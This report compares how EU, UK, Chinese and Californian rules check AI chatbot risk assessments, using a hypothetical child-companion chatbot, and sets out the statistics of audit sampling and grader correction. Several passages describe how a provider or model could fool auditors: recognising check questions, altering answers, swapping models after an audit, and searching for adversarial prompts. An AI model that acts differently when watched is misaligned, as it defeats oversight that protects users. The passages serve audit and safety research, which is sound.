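Juniper's text chat needs no conformity assessment. But if its voice mode inferred sadness from the sound of a child's voice, Juniper would be an emotion recognition system, and its maker would need a notified body to assess it unless the maker had applied the official standards. Those standards are late, which is one reason the omnibus gives for postponing the rules. A notified body would examine Juniper because it detects emotions, although its replies to the child may be the greater danger.

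A notified body has deeper access than a DSA auditor, though hardly any consumer chatbot will go through a notified body's assessment. Under the AI Act's Annex VII, it can inspect the company's training and testing data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the company's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can examine the model itself, including its parameters. This white-box access would let an auditor determine whether Juniper's filter or its underlying model was responsible for a clean result.

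The process gives the public little information. Providers must enter most Annex III systems in an EU database, with a description and a declaration of conformity, but they do not have to publish the risk assessment.

The act's fundamental-rights impact assessment applies even more narrowly. Only certain organisations that use a high-risk system must carry it out, mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The organisation notifies the authority of its results, but no outsider has to verify them. The omnibus lets the organisation reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment and directs the Commission's AI Office to supply a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. This will save time, but an auditor may learn little from an automatically completed form about who considered the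 risks.

The omnibus also changed the timetable:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the deadline for generators already on sale before August 2026 to mark their output as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for high-risk systems under Annex III, including the fundamental-rights impact assessment |
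| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk systems under product-safety law |

A high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly. As in California, an early launch can delay an assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### The ban on sexual images and the AI Office's powers

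The ban that applies from 2 December 2026 matters more to consumer image generators than the high-risk rules. It covers systems built to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers a general image generator if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it.

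This is close to an outcome test. Under the omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users make foreseeable attempts to get around them. But the omnibus sets no acceptable failure rate and requires no audit. A provider could decide that one successful attempt in 10,000 is low enough, and nobody would check that decision unless an authority investigated.

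Testing for this harm is legally difficult because a successful test produces an illegal image. For child sexual abuse material, the omnibus states that the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming where national law provides a defence, so testers still have to find out what each country allows.

The AI Office enforces the rules for many of the largest products. It has sole authority over most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and over those that form part of a designated platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets both conditions. A national authority enforces the rules for Juniper, which runs on another firm's model.

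The AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. It can order the company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them. It can also order the company to keep data, which would help with the problem of deleted conversations. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it can open a formal investigation, but it may use many of its powers before then. These powers are much stronger than the rights of an auditor under Adam's Law, where an operator can forbid the auditor to take notes. However, the AI Office is not obliged to inspect any product routinely.

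The omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessment and audit the starting point for examining AI systems on designated services, and lets DSA officials ask the AI Office for its opinion. But authorities may use information they obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which could make ChatGPT harder to supervise. For example, if an AI Office inspection found evidence that a safeguard failed in long conversations, DSA officials might have to obtain the same evidence again under their own powers.

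### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which underlie most chatbots. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that outside experts drafted at the Commission's invitation, describes how developers can meet these duties. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter commit to bringing in qualified independent evaluators. They can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and fail to find anyone suitable.

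Evaluators also receive free access after release, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. This would help them distinguish the model's behaviour from the effects of its filters. But the code focuses on a few large-scale dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Developers may identify other risks, but the code does not specifically commit them to having an outsider test whether the model encourages a child to self-harm.

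A developer sends its full safety report on a model to the AI Office and publishes a summary if that is necessary to reduce the risks. The omnibus confirms that signing the code creates no legal presumption of compliance. An evaluation of the model does not cover what a company like Juniper's maker builds on it.

### The UK: the regulator as checker

The UK's Online Safety Act requires online services within its scope to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content. Services that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to children. The illegal content assessment must be "suitable and sufficient", according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, set a deadline of mid-March 2025 for the first illegal content assessments. Companies must keep their assessments up to date and revise them before making a significant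 change to the service.

The act has no equivalent of the DSA's yearly audit. Ofcom does the checking. Section 100 lets it demand any information it needs to do its work, and require a company to let officials watch its systems or tests run in real time. Under section 104, Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person", an outside expert, to report on a possible failure to comply, or tell the company to appoint one whom Ofcom approves. The company pays and must give the expert reasonable assistance.

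Ofcom decides what a skilled person's report has to cover, so the skilled person could hold long conversations with a chatbot while posing as a fictional 15-year-old. This avoids a weakness of audits in California and the EU, where the auditor depends on the company for work. However, someone at Ofcom first has to suspect a problem or think the risk worth investigating.

Some evidence suggests that this scrutiny changes companies' risk assessments. Ofcom (2026) announced that Snapchat had improved its risk assessment as a result of enforcement action. *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported that Mark Bunting, an Ofcom official, said in November 2025 that several large platforms would have to update weak or incomplete assessments. A better assessment does not establish that the service became safer, but a weak one can go uncorrected for years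 if nobody reads it.

The larger problem is that Parliament wrote the act mainly for services where users see each other's content, for search engines and for pornography. A chatbot falls outside the act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Juniper would probably meet all three conditions, so its maker would have no duty to assess the risk of self-harm.

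Small differences in design can bring a chatbot within the scope of the UK's Online Safety Act. An app that lets users share chatbots they have made counts as a service where users see each other's content. A chatbot that searches more than one website may count as a search service under the definition quoted in Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) adds that a chatbot's replies can trigger duties when people share them on another platform. Bunting described Ofcom's approach to products like ChatGPT as "case by case".

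Ofcom's investigation of Novi, which runs a companion chatbot, shows the effect of these boundaries. Ofcom opened it in January 2026 to check whether the company had adequate age checks to keep children from pornographic material. The act may not cover the separate question of whether the chatbot handles a lonely or suicidal user safely, if the service only generates text for one user.

In February 2026 the government announced a plan to bring all chatbots under the act's rules on illegal content, as Tech Newsday's *The U.K. targets AI chatbots in online safety crackdown* (2026) reported. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) reported that the government also planned an amendment on preserving children's social media data, and new powers to act quickly after a consultation on children's digital lives. Rules limited to illegal content would cover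 encouraging suicide, which is a crime in the UK, but not the many lawful replies that could harm a child with an eating disorder.

Companies must keep a written record of each assessment, but only the largest services, which Ofcom places in special categories, must publish a summary of the findings. For other services, the public mostly learns what Ofcom chooses to announce about its investigations.

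### China's numerical test

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), in effect since 1 November 2025, specifies what to test and what counts as a pass.

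The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and range from inciting the overthrow of the state to promoting violence or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and counselling.

| Test | Size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
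|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content, judged by people | At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of outputs free of all 31 risks |
| Safety of generated content, judged by software | The same bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

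The company must update these question banks at least once a month. The standard also requires checks of each type of training data, such as text or images. For each type, people must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and find at least 96% acceptable, and an automated check of at least 10% of the data must find at least 98% of that sample acceptable.

These numbers give an assessor a test that a product can fail, which the other regimes mostly lack. A DSA auditor may have to start from the company's own benchmark, and California sets no threshold for harmful replies. The cap on refusals is also valuable, because a test that counts needless refusals could have exposed the blocked replies that led Juniper's product manager to weaken the filter.

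A model can reach the 90% pass mark while failing every question about a single harm. Encouraging self-harm fits best under endangering someone's physical or mental health, for which the bank needs at least 20 questions. If a bank of 2,000 has only 20, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that gave a harmful answer to all ten but made no other mistakes would score 99% and pass. Without its filter, Juniper's model failed on one in five self-harm messages. At that rate, it would give about two harmful answers to these questions in the whole sample.

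The test of questions that a model should refuse may not detect this either. It only has to cover the 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination, each of which also has at least 50 questions in the main question bank. The questions cover political content more closely than users' mental health, which reflects the Chinese government's priorities.

The company may also write the questions itself. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, and its instructions for building the banks do not require separate questions for training and assessment. A model could therefore learn to answer the questions in the bank safely but still fail when a teenager asks the same thing in different words. The test also consists of individual questions, so it would miss Juniper's failure over forty messages.

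China's numerical test measures the model's raw output, before any filter. This prevents a strong filter from hiding a poor model, but the score does not describe what users see. The standard covers the rest of the service largely through a long process check. The assessor reads training records, contracts and monitoring logs, verifies that different people labelled and reviewed the data, and looks for a new safety assessment after each important model update.

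The standard is written for service providers, but outside evaluators and the authorities can also use it as a reference. It does not require an independent audit. As a recommended standard, it is less binding than a law, and its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the stricter measures can be fully enforced, because competition in China is fierce and companies release models quickly. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of services that have completed their filing, but the lists do not show how each service scored.

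### China's rules for human-like companions

Since 15 July 2026, China has also regulated AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they need a guardian's consent before offering any other companion service to a child under 14.

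In China, a provider must assess its service and report to the provincial cyberspace authority before launch, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Under the user thresholds, a product that has grown must be assessed again even if the provider has not changed it. California has no comparable user threshold.

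The assessment must cover how the provider identifies users in extreme distress and responds to emergencies, how it protects minors and elderly people, and how it handles complaints. It must also report how many people use the service, for how long, and their ages. California's legislature removed similar requirements from its bill in August. A reviewer could use the usage figures to roughly estimate exposure. A safeguard failure rate of one in 10,000 conversations matters more on a service that teenagers use for three hours a day.

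The provincial authority reviews the reports in writing every year. If a provider has not done an assessment, the authority can order one and inspect the premises. App stores must confirm that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing before listing it, and can remove an app that breaks the rules. Exclusion from app stores probably worries companies more than the fines, which are capped at about $30,000 where no other law sets a penalty.

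Latham & Watkins mention no pass mark for emotional harms and no compulsory outside test of the chatbot. A written review can show that a provider has no crisis procedure, but to learn whether an existing procedure works, the reviewer would have to test the service or read conversations. The rules do require compliance audits of how providers process minors' personal information, but that is a different risk.

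### How the regimes compare

Juniper's obligations depend heavily on where it is sold. In the EU, it is too small for a DSA audit, and its text chat needs no conformity assessment. In the UK, it probably falls outside the Online Safety Act. A Chinese provider of the same product would have to submit an assessment before launch, though an independent auditor would not necessarily test it. In California, Juniper's maker must write assessments but needs no audit until 2032.

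| Regime | What the company must assess | Who checks | What the checker may see | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Services Act | Systemic risks of services with at least 45 million EU users, every year | An independent auditor hired by the company, every year | All relevant data and premises; answers from the company | The audit report, risk assessment results and company's response, with redactions |
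| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Usually the provider; a notified body for some biometric systems and regulated products | For a notified body: documents, data, its own tests and, as a last resort, the model's parameters | A database entry for most Annex III systems |
| UK: Online Safety Act | Illegal content and risks to children, on services within scope | Ofcom, or a skilled person, when Ofcom decides to act | Any information Ofcom needs, including live tests | Summaries from the largest services; Ofcom's announcements |
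| China: generative AI services | 31 risks, with numerical pass marks, plus training data and safeguards | The provider or an outside evaluator; the authorities handle filing | Training data, internal records and the model's raw output | Whether the service has completed its filing |
| China: human-like companions | Safeguards, crisis response, training data and patterns of use | The provincial authority, in a yearly written review; app stores confirm filing | The assessment report; the premises, if the authority inspects | Little beyond whether app stores list the product |
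| California: Adam's Law | Covered harms to children, before a new or substantially modified release | An independent auditor hired by the company, every two years from 2029; smaller companies exempt until 2032 | Documents reasonably necessary for the audit; no stated right to test | The company's child safety policy and its own summary of the audit |

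## What testing a sample of outputs can prove

China's standard sets a minimum sample of 1,000 questions, while the other regimes leave the number of tests to the company, its auditor or the regulator. There are statistical limits to what a sample of any size can prove, and they matter most for the most serious harms, which tend to be rare.

### When a test finds no harm

Suppose an auditor holds n test conversations with a chatbot and finds no harmful reply. If the true rate of harm is p, and the outcome of one conversation gives no information about the next, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the highest plausible rate of harm is the one at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, a 95% upper bound that statisticians call the rule of three.

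If a sample of 1,000 conversations contains no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful conversations could still be 0.3%. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that would be 30,000 harmful conversations.

| Clean, independent conversations | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm | Harmful conversations a day that the bound allows, out of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
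| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

Common benchmarks are too small to rule out harm rates well below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would get a clean result 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Reducing that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest set it reviewed had 2,100.

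A clean result does not show that harm exists, since the true rate could be zero. Tests are much better at finding a common fault than at ruling out a rare one. Juniper's fault appeared in 6% of long conversations, so an auditor who held only 50 long conversations would have had a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The same reasoning applies when a test finds a few harmful replies. Juniper's maker reported 2 harmful replies in 1,000, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.63%. At that rate, a child who sends 20 risky messages has a 12% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply, compared with 3.9% at the reported rate.

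Dividing a test among many harms weakens the result for each. If an auditor splits 1,000 conversations evenly among the 14 behaviours on California's list, each behaviour gets about 71. Even if none of those 71 shows the behaviour, its true rate could be as high as about 4%. A sample under the Chinese standard might contain only ten questions about self-harm. Even if the model answered all ten safely, its true failure rate on such questions could be as high as 26%.

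The auditor also needs to know how often the company ran the test. A product with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 conversations, but if the company runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one such result is 64%. A company can get a misleading result this way innocently, for example when engineers retest after every small fix and file only the last report.

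### Comparing two versions

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether an update made a product worse. Suppose Juniper's maker reran its test after weakening the filter and found 5 harmful replies in 1,000 instead of 2. If the two versions were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. The company could honestly write that it found no clear increase in risk, and so avoid an early audit under Adam's Law.

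The company would need nearly 12,000 messages for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.2% to 0.4%. It can often use fewer if it sends the same messages to both versions and compares the two replies to each message. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach for comparing models.

Chatbots add their own noise because they can answer the same message differently each time. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing such tests, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

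### Estimating harms too rare to sample

Plain sampling becomes impractical for very rare harms. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion as too low to estimate this way. But a harm that occurs once in a million queries happens about once a day on a service that receives a million queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

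Researchers have tried to estimate these rates indirectly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a given harmful behaviour. They found that the highest of these probabilities grew predictably as they added queries, which let them forecast behaviour for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. *Estimating Tail Risks* instead steers a model's behaviour, which usually requires white-box access, and combines this with standard statistical methods for rare events.

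These methods need far fewer tests but more assumptions. A forecast holds only if the pattern in the test continues beyond it, an assumption the rule of three does not require. An auditor who uses a forecast should therefore present it as a forecast, not a bound.

### Why similar prompts count for less

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test prompts are usually variations on a smaller set of scenarios. A tester may write 50 scenarios about self-harm and word each one 20 ways. If the chatbot handles one version safely, it will probably handle the other 19 safely too, so these 1,000 prompts provide much less information than 1,000 unrelated ones.

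Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of prompts in each family, or cluster, and r is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. The prompts are effectively independent if r is 0, and each cluster counts as a single prompt if r is 1. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

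With 20 prompts per cluster and a within-cluster correlation of r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 1,000 prompts then provide about as much information as 149 independent ones, so a test that finds no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 2% instead of 0.3%.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, at least in tests of ability. Using Anthropic's models on several benchmarks, Miller compared the usual margin of error with the correct one, which allows for clusters. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the correct margin was 1.88 times as wide. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 and makes the 2,500 questions equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct margin was about three times as wide, so the questions were equivalent to only about 1,000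 independent ones. Harmful replies may cluster more or less than wrong answers.

A test that finds no harm does not help the auditor estimate r, because every outcome is the same. The auditor has to take r from earlier tests that did find harm, or assume a high value to be safe. Either way, the report should state how many separate scenarios the test contained, as well as how many prompts.

Asking the same question repeatedly also creates a cluster, but it can still be useful. *Estimating Tail Risks* found that significantly more queries produced at least one harmful output when they were sampled repeatedly than when they were tried once. A chatbot may pass a prompt once but fail it on the thirtieth attempt, and a popular chatbot will receive some questions thousands of times.

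### From test prompts to users

Testers deliberately write difficult prompts, while most people ask about homework or dinner, so the rate of harm on test prompts can't be taken as the rate among users. A chatbot that fails on 2% of test messages about self-harm does not necessarily fail in 2% of all conversations. It may also be unsafe for someone in crisis even if its overall failure rate is low.

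An auditor can connect the two by reweighting. This means sorting conversations into types, measuring the rate of harm for each, and multiplying each rate by that type's share of real use. Suppose a test of a service with ten million conversations a day gave these results:

| Type of conversation | Tested | Harmful | Rate in the test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 500 | 0 | 0% | 97% |
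| User mentions feeling low | 400 | 8 | 2% | 2.9% |
| User describes a plan for self-harm | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.1% |

The raw rate in the test is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%. The reweighted rate is (0.97 × 0) + (0.029 × 0.02) + (0.001 × 0.10), or 0.068%, which is about 6,800 harmful conversations a day. About 1,000 of those involve a user who has described a plan for self-harm, so the auditor should report the 10% rate for that group separately.

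Reweighting also shows a weakness in the test, because most of the uncertainty about the total comes from everyday chats, which the tester considered least dangerous. All 500 of the everyday chats tested were clean, but the true rate of harm could still be as high as 0.6%. Since everyday chats make up 97% of use, they could include up to 58,000 harmful conversations a day.

The auditor has to get the shares of real use from the company's records, either through a sample of conversations or through aggregate figures that the auditor can check. Under Adam's Law, the auditor may have few conversations to sample. Without the shares, the auditor can report only how the chatbot performs on a described set of prompts.

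### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Nobody can read 300,000 conversations, so companies and auditors use automated graders. A grader's accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. The observed rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

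Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models used as graders:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 2% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99. The corrected rate of harmful replies is 0.01 / 0.79, or 1.27%. Out of 10,000 replies, about 127 are harmful, and the grader catches 101 of them. It also flags 99 acceptable replies, so nearly half of its flags are false alarms.

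If the specificity is 0.98 instead, the corrected rate is zero, because a grader that wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies would flag 2% of all replies even if none were harmful. A difference of one percentage point in specificity therefore changes the finding from a serious problem to no detectable problem.

Measuring specificity that precisely requires people to label many replies by hand. If they label 200 replies as acceptable and the grader wrongly flags two, the estimate is 0.99, but the true value could easily be 0.97. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected rate that accounts for both the size of the test and the number of replies people labelled to measure the grader's accuracy.

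With 10,000 graded replies, and 500 acceptable and 500 harmful replies labelled by hand, the formula gives a 95% range of roughly 0.1% to 2.4% around the estimate of 1.27% in the example above. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, and almost none from uncertainty about the sensitivity. When harm is rare, people should therefore spend most of their labelling time on acceptable replies.

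The correction becomes less stable as the grader gets worse. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction's variance grows with 1/J², where J is the grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so halving J quadruples the variance.

A measurement of a grader's accuracy on one set of replies may also not apply to another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid on a different mix of replies if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether a reply is truly good or bad. Fiedler found that this condition can fail. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, and applying the same correction to both models produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. If Juniper's supplier updates the underlying model, Juniper's maker should measure the grader's accuracy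 again on the new replies.

For very rare harms, even a good grader produces mostly false alarms. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and a specificity of 0.99, it would flag about 100 acceptable replies for every harmful one. The correction is then of little use, and it is more practical for people to read every flagged reply. If they judge correctly, this removes the false alarms but not the misses. If they confirm that no flagged reply is harmful, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.80, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or from 0.3% to about 0.38% for 1,000 conversations. People should also read a random sample of the replies the grader passed, because its sensitivity may be lower than they think.

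### When a system may behave differently under audit

The calculations so far assume that the auditor sees the same behaviour that users see, but another branch of theory drops that assumption. Most of it concerns programs that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and measures fairness by the gap between two groups' approval rates. Its theorems describe the worst case and do not estimate how often companies mislead auditors.

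Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, studied services that explain their decisions to users who have only black-box access. They proved that a user can never confirm from a single explanation that the service gave its real reason, just as a person turned away from a nightclub cannot tell whether the bouncer's excuse is true. Comparing many answers can expose a contradiction, and one contradiction proves that something is wrong, but proving that there are none could require testing every possible input. In an experiment on credit decisions, they calculated that a user would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs of test profiles to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction, depending on the characteristic.

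A company might also change its model after the audit. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) assumes that it may do so as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's past questions. Random sampling measures the original model accurately but does not necessarily limit how the new one answers other questions. The paper calls an audit "manipulation-proof" if its estimate would remain accurate for every model the company could switch to. It gives methods for choosing questions that achieve this, but the auditor must know which family of models the company uses. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) extends this approach to several groups.

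Knowing the model family helps little if its models are flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that, for such models, no method of choosing questions protects better against later changes than random sampling. If the auditor has checked 10% of each group, later changes could put the gap between the groups anywhere in a range covering 90% of all possible values. They concluded that regulators need more than black-box access.

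The more decisions an auditor checks, the less the gap can grow after the audit. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) gives a lower bound of (N − B)/s on how much it could still grow, where N is the number of people whose decisions could widen the gap if they changed, B is the number the auditor checks, and s is the size of the larger group. If there are two groups of 5,000 people and half of each is approved, N is 5,000. The gap could then still grow by 80 percentage points after 1,000 checks, and by 20 after 4,000. This assumes that the company can build any model it likes. In experiments with ordinary types of model, the possible change was smaller.

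These results are a warning for chatbot audits because large language models are very flexible, but the numbers do not apply directly to chatbots. A chatbot does not choose between two answers, and a model that behaved arbitrarily outside the audit questions would probably be useless to customers. Changes made for innocent reasons, such as the weakening of Juniper's filter, can reduce an audit's value just as much.

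### What secret and unannounced questions recover

Auditors can recover some protection by keeping information from the company. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers an auditor who compares the company's answers with reference data showing what good answers look like. It proves that a company that knows this data exactly can always give answers that seem both fair and honest. If the data is private, the auditor has some chance of detecting altered answers. This guarantee assumes that the data is accurate enough for an honest company to match it. Otherwise, the auditor would accuse honest companies too. Public benchmarks are therefore a weak basis for an audit when the auditor has reason to distrust the company.

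Secret check questions work in a similar way. The auditor already knows how the service answers these questions for ordinary users and mixes them with the others. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the chance of detecting altered answers:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qa)ᵏ

Here, a is the share of answers that the company altered, k is the number of check questions, and q is the chance that the company cannot recognise a check question. If the company altered 2% of its answers and could recognise none of the check questions, 50 check questions would have a 64% chance of revealing the alterations, and 150 would have a 95% chance. This is the rule of three applied to altered answers instead of harmful ones.

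In their proposal, the company also answers a large set of questions, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. In their calculations on three datasets, this secrecy often roughly doubled the chance of detection. With 50 check questions, the chance rose from 20% to 36% for gender in a credit dataset, and from 68% to 90% for race in a dataset on reoffending. For a small language group in a hate-speech dataset, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. Secrecy therefore helps least when an audit concerns a small minority of users, such as children in crisis.

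Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the terms Japanese regulators searched for in its public library of advertisements, and that the results gave a misleading picture of how many scam advertisements remained.

For a chatbot, the simplest protection is to test through ordinary accounts without notice. If the company cannot distinguish the auditor from a customer, the auditor sees what customers see, and the earlier sampling bounds apply again, but only to the period of the test. The auditor has to keep testing to learn about later versions. Check questions are harder to use with a chatbot because a different reply to the same question may be ordinary variation. The auditor has to compare rates of harm over many replies, which requires samples as large as those needed to compare two versions.

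### Where the assumptions break

Test conversations may not be independent even when every prompt is different. Companion chatbots often remember earlier conversations, so 50 conversations from one test account form a cluster. A filter that stops working for an hour affects every conversation in that hour, and an auditor who runs the whole test in one afternoon will probably miss the failure. Spreading tests over many accounts and days reduces both problems.

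Spreading test conversations over time makes it more likely that the product changes during the test. At 5,000 conversations a day, an auditor would need 60 days to reach 300,000. If the company updates the chatbot every 30 days, each version gets only 150,000 conversations, and finding no harmful outputs supports an upper bound on the harm rate of 1 in 50,000 for each version instead of 1 in 100,000. Combining the results would require evidence that the update did not affect the harm, which is partly what the auditor is trying to find out.

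The population of users changes too. In the reweighting example, if conversations about a plan for self-harm rose from 0.1% to 0.5% of use and everyday chat fell by the same amount, the overall rate of harm would rise from 0.068% to 0.108% even if the product stayed the same. This could happen if a companion app became popular among teenagers in treatment for depression. The company might not notice, since children can lie about their age and many users never tell a chatbot that they are ill.

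## What access auditors need and how it is given

An outside auditor can count harmful replies, but only the company knows how often it ran its own test, how many real conversations involve self-harm, and which version of the model is in use. How much of a risk assessment an auditor can check therefore depends on what the company lets them see and do.

### Matching access to the five claims

Each of the five claims behind Juniper's entry calls for different access:

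| Claim | Access that tests it best | What weaker access would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The list of harms is complete | Incident logs, complaints, anonymised conversations, interviews with support and safety staff | Through the public interface, auditors find only the harms they think to look for |
| The measurements are sound | Test messages, replies, the grader's labels and a record of every run | A final report does not show the runs the company discarded |
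| The safeguards exist | Design records, code and logs from the live service | A policy shows only what the company intended |
| The safeguards work | Test accounts of the right age, the product with its filter on and off, a sample of real conversations | With the filter always on, auditors cannot tell how much depends on it |
| The product on sale is the one assessed | Version records, an ordinary customer account, and the audited copy for comparison | The company's test environment may run a different version |

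To test how a product works for children, an auditor needs an account that the company's systems treat as a child's. An adult tester can enter a false birthday, but a service that estimates age from behaviour may still class the tester as an adult and apply the adult settings. The company can supply test accounts with a fixed age, but it then knows which accounts are the auditor's. A sensible compromise is to run most of the test on supplied accounts and repeat part of it on accounts the company does not know about.

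Auditors who can test the model without its outer filter can see how much a good result depends on that filter. Juniper's model gave 200 harmful replies in 1,000 without the filter and 2 with it, so the filter caught 99% of them. Another product might have a model that gives only 4 harmful replies in 1,000 and a filter that catches half. The two products look equally safe from outside because both give 2 harmful replies in 1,000. But if Juniper's filter slipped from 99% to 90%, its harmful replies would rise to 20 in 1,000, while the other product would give only 4 even with no filter.

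Interviews matter most where records are incomplete. An engineer who ran a safety test 20 times before it passed will probably remember doing so, even if nobody wrote it down. Managers may have coached their staff, so interviews are more useful for learning which records to request than as proof on their own.

An auditor doesn't strictly need the model's weights to check any of the five claims, although weights help in finding failures too rare or strange for ordinary testing. Juniper's maker could not share them anyway, because another firm supplies its model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if somebody has audited that model too.

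### Whether black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access. At the time, as far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had worked mainly with black-box access and brief documents from the developer.

One argument for giving auditors more than black-box access is that a finite test can reveal a failure but never rule one out. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and with black-box access they cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can also fix the answers to those questions and nothing else.

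White-box access lets an auditor search more systematically, by calculating which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer and making them step by step. Many prompts found this way look like gibberish, so human testers would be very unlikely to think of them. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on a few harmful examples to see whether an ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

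A third option is to examine the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations in which the chatbot doesn't pander. If a classifier cannot predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander, because its answers can hardly depend on information the model does not contain. An auditor might use the same method to check whether a chatbot's replies could depend on the user being a child.

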